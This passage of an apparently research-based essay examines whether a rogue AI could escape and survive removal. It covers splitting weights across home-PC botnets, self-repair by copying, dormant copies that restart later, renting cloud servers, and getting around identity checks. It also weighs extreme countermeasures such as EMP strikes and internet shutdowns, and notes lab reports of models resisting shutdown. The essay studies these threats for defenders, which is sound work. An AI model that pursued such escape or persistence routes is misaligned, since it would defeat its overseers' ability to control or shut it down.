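Dubber and Lazar expect a split model to repair itself by copying its surviving pieces to new machines. Sending a 4 GB piece over a typical home connection takes about nine minutes, so a pool of machines could easily replace copies faster than a months-long cleanup removed them. But the pool could not restore a piece once every copy was gone, so a sudden, coordinated cleanup would be far more effective than a gradual one.

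Real cleanups do not remove machines at random, because a single security update may protect every computer with the same flaw. That would remove many machines at once from either kind of pool.

### Running and merely surviving

A trillion-parameter model that takes 52 minutes to write a 500-token reply on a chain of home PCs would be useless for anything urgent. Dubber and Lazar accept that delay and bandwidth limit such a system, but call these engineering problems that well-funded states could solve within a few years. The Petals results only partly support this, because better engineering can shorten the delay between distant homes but not remove it.

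Storing a model's weights doesn't require a fast connection. The LessWrong author argued that an agent could lie dormant on local computers and spread again from a single surviving copy. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containment, which stops an AI system from acting freely, from neutralization, which removes it so that it can't return. If governments lifted their emergency measures after containment alone, the threat could return.

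Gruetzemacher imagines a system that stores pieces of its weights on many consumer devices and restarts after the emergency is over. It might run very slowly, but it could use what it had learned from its first failure. This thought experiment requires every piece to survive, along with a program that can reassemble them.

A complete stored copy is harder for defenders to deal with than a model spread across many devices. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight fits on one ordinary hard drive. Barnett calls verifying that a developer has deleted a model an unsolved problem, because normal training leaves copies and saved versions on many machines.

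If a developer has released a model's weights openly, a botnet makes them almost no harder to remove. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that open models quickly appear on file-sharing networks and cloud drives. Thousands of people may then have a copy. A botnet would matter more for stolen weights that few people had, or for records that an agent had made since its release.

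Whether a model counts as removed while copies of its weights remain in storage depends on what people are trying to prevent. Stored weights can't do anything until a person or a program loads them onto suitable hardware. Deleting every copy may be impossible, but defenders can still try to control the machines that could run one.

### Rented servers

An agent with money would have little reason to run a large model on a botnet. In the LessWrong post's scenario, the agent instead opens an account with a cloud company, rents a machine and installs a copy of itself. The post supposes that a GPU costs $1 an hour and asks whether an agent could steadily earn that much. At that price, a server with eight H100s would cost about $70,000 a year. It could hold the 4-bit trillion-parameter model that would otherwise need 125 home PCs, and run it far faster.

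Rented servers are also easier to switch off. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) call it technically straightforward to shut down an AI system that runs only in data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. In their ratings of how ready different controls were, monitoring at data centres faced no technological hurdles, while monitoring or restricting consumer computers did not yet have a working prototype.

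They recommend strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and online job markets. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found in February that AI models could not reliably pass such checks, and that researchers had seen models resist shutdown only in certain laboratory settings. These findings may already be out of date, since the same report says the length of tasks that agents can complete had been doubling every seven months. The checks also work only if nearly all providers carry them out, and the participant who rented 24 H100s had not faced one.

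If an agent found people to buy servers for it, no cloud company could switch the servers off, and investigators would have to find them. If the agent paid an AI company for access to a model, it would need hardly any hardware, but the company could close its account. The cheapest and fastest options therefore leave the agent most dependent on businesses that can cut it off. A botnet avoids that dependence but is much slower.

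### Central services and peer-to-peer botnets

Most of the training runs depended on a central service, such as Pluralis-8B's admission service or INTELLECT-2's training cluster, and would have stopped without it. Petals has no such service, so defenders may not be able to stop a pool that only runs a model by shutting down one service.

The central services also protected the training runs from faulty or dishonest nodes. Petals lacks that protection, and a rogue model on a similar pool would be just as exposed if defenders controlled some of its machines. Dubber and Lazar recommend research into defences that feed a rogue system corrupted data.

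Criminals' peer-to-peer botnets, in which infected machines pass commands to each other, have a mixed record of resisting removal. Police forces and companies from several countries took down GameOver Zeus, a botnet of 500,000 to a million computers, in June 2014. Mozi, a botnet of routers and video recorders, outlasted the reported arrest of its makers in 2021. It collapsed in August 2023, after someone with the right cryptographic key sent a command that disabled it.

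A botnet can also persist after its controllers lose access to it. In 2009, defenders cut Conficker, one of the largest botnets ever, off from its controllers. Six years later, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found that nearly a million computers were still infected, although the criminals had long since abandoned them.

These cases support the view that complete removal is rare, but they are a better guide to small models than to large ones. An infected router could stay in Mozi without the owner noticing because the program used so little of the router's capacity. Each Conficker infection could also survive without the others, as a small model could, but one stage of a large model depends on the rest.

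### Shutting down the network itself

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures and found none reliable. One is to set off nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations, buildings would shield many computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Another is to release AI programs that hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computing power, but these don't exist yet and people might lose control of them too.

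The third is to shut down the internet, which has no central off switch. It has more than a thousand exchange points, where networks connect to each other, and over 600 submarine cables in use or planned. Vermeer concludes that a shutdown could at best contain a rogue AI, and people would then have to eradicate it without the internet to help them coordinate.

A network shutdown would immediately stop a model split between homes wherever its connections failed, because the model needs the network for every token. A partial shutdown that only lengthened delays would slow it down. A small model on a single PC could keep running, but it could no longer spread or communicate with other copies.

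Less drastic responses depend on knowing what to target. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack.

How hard a model is to remove also depends on timing. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI system escapes when it still depends on a few identifiable machines and has no backups elsewhere. The length of this period depends partly on connection speed. The model that Air and colleagues used would take hours to upload from a typical home, but only two minutes over an 8 Gbit/s link between data centres.
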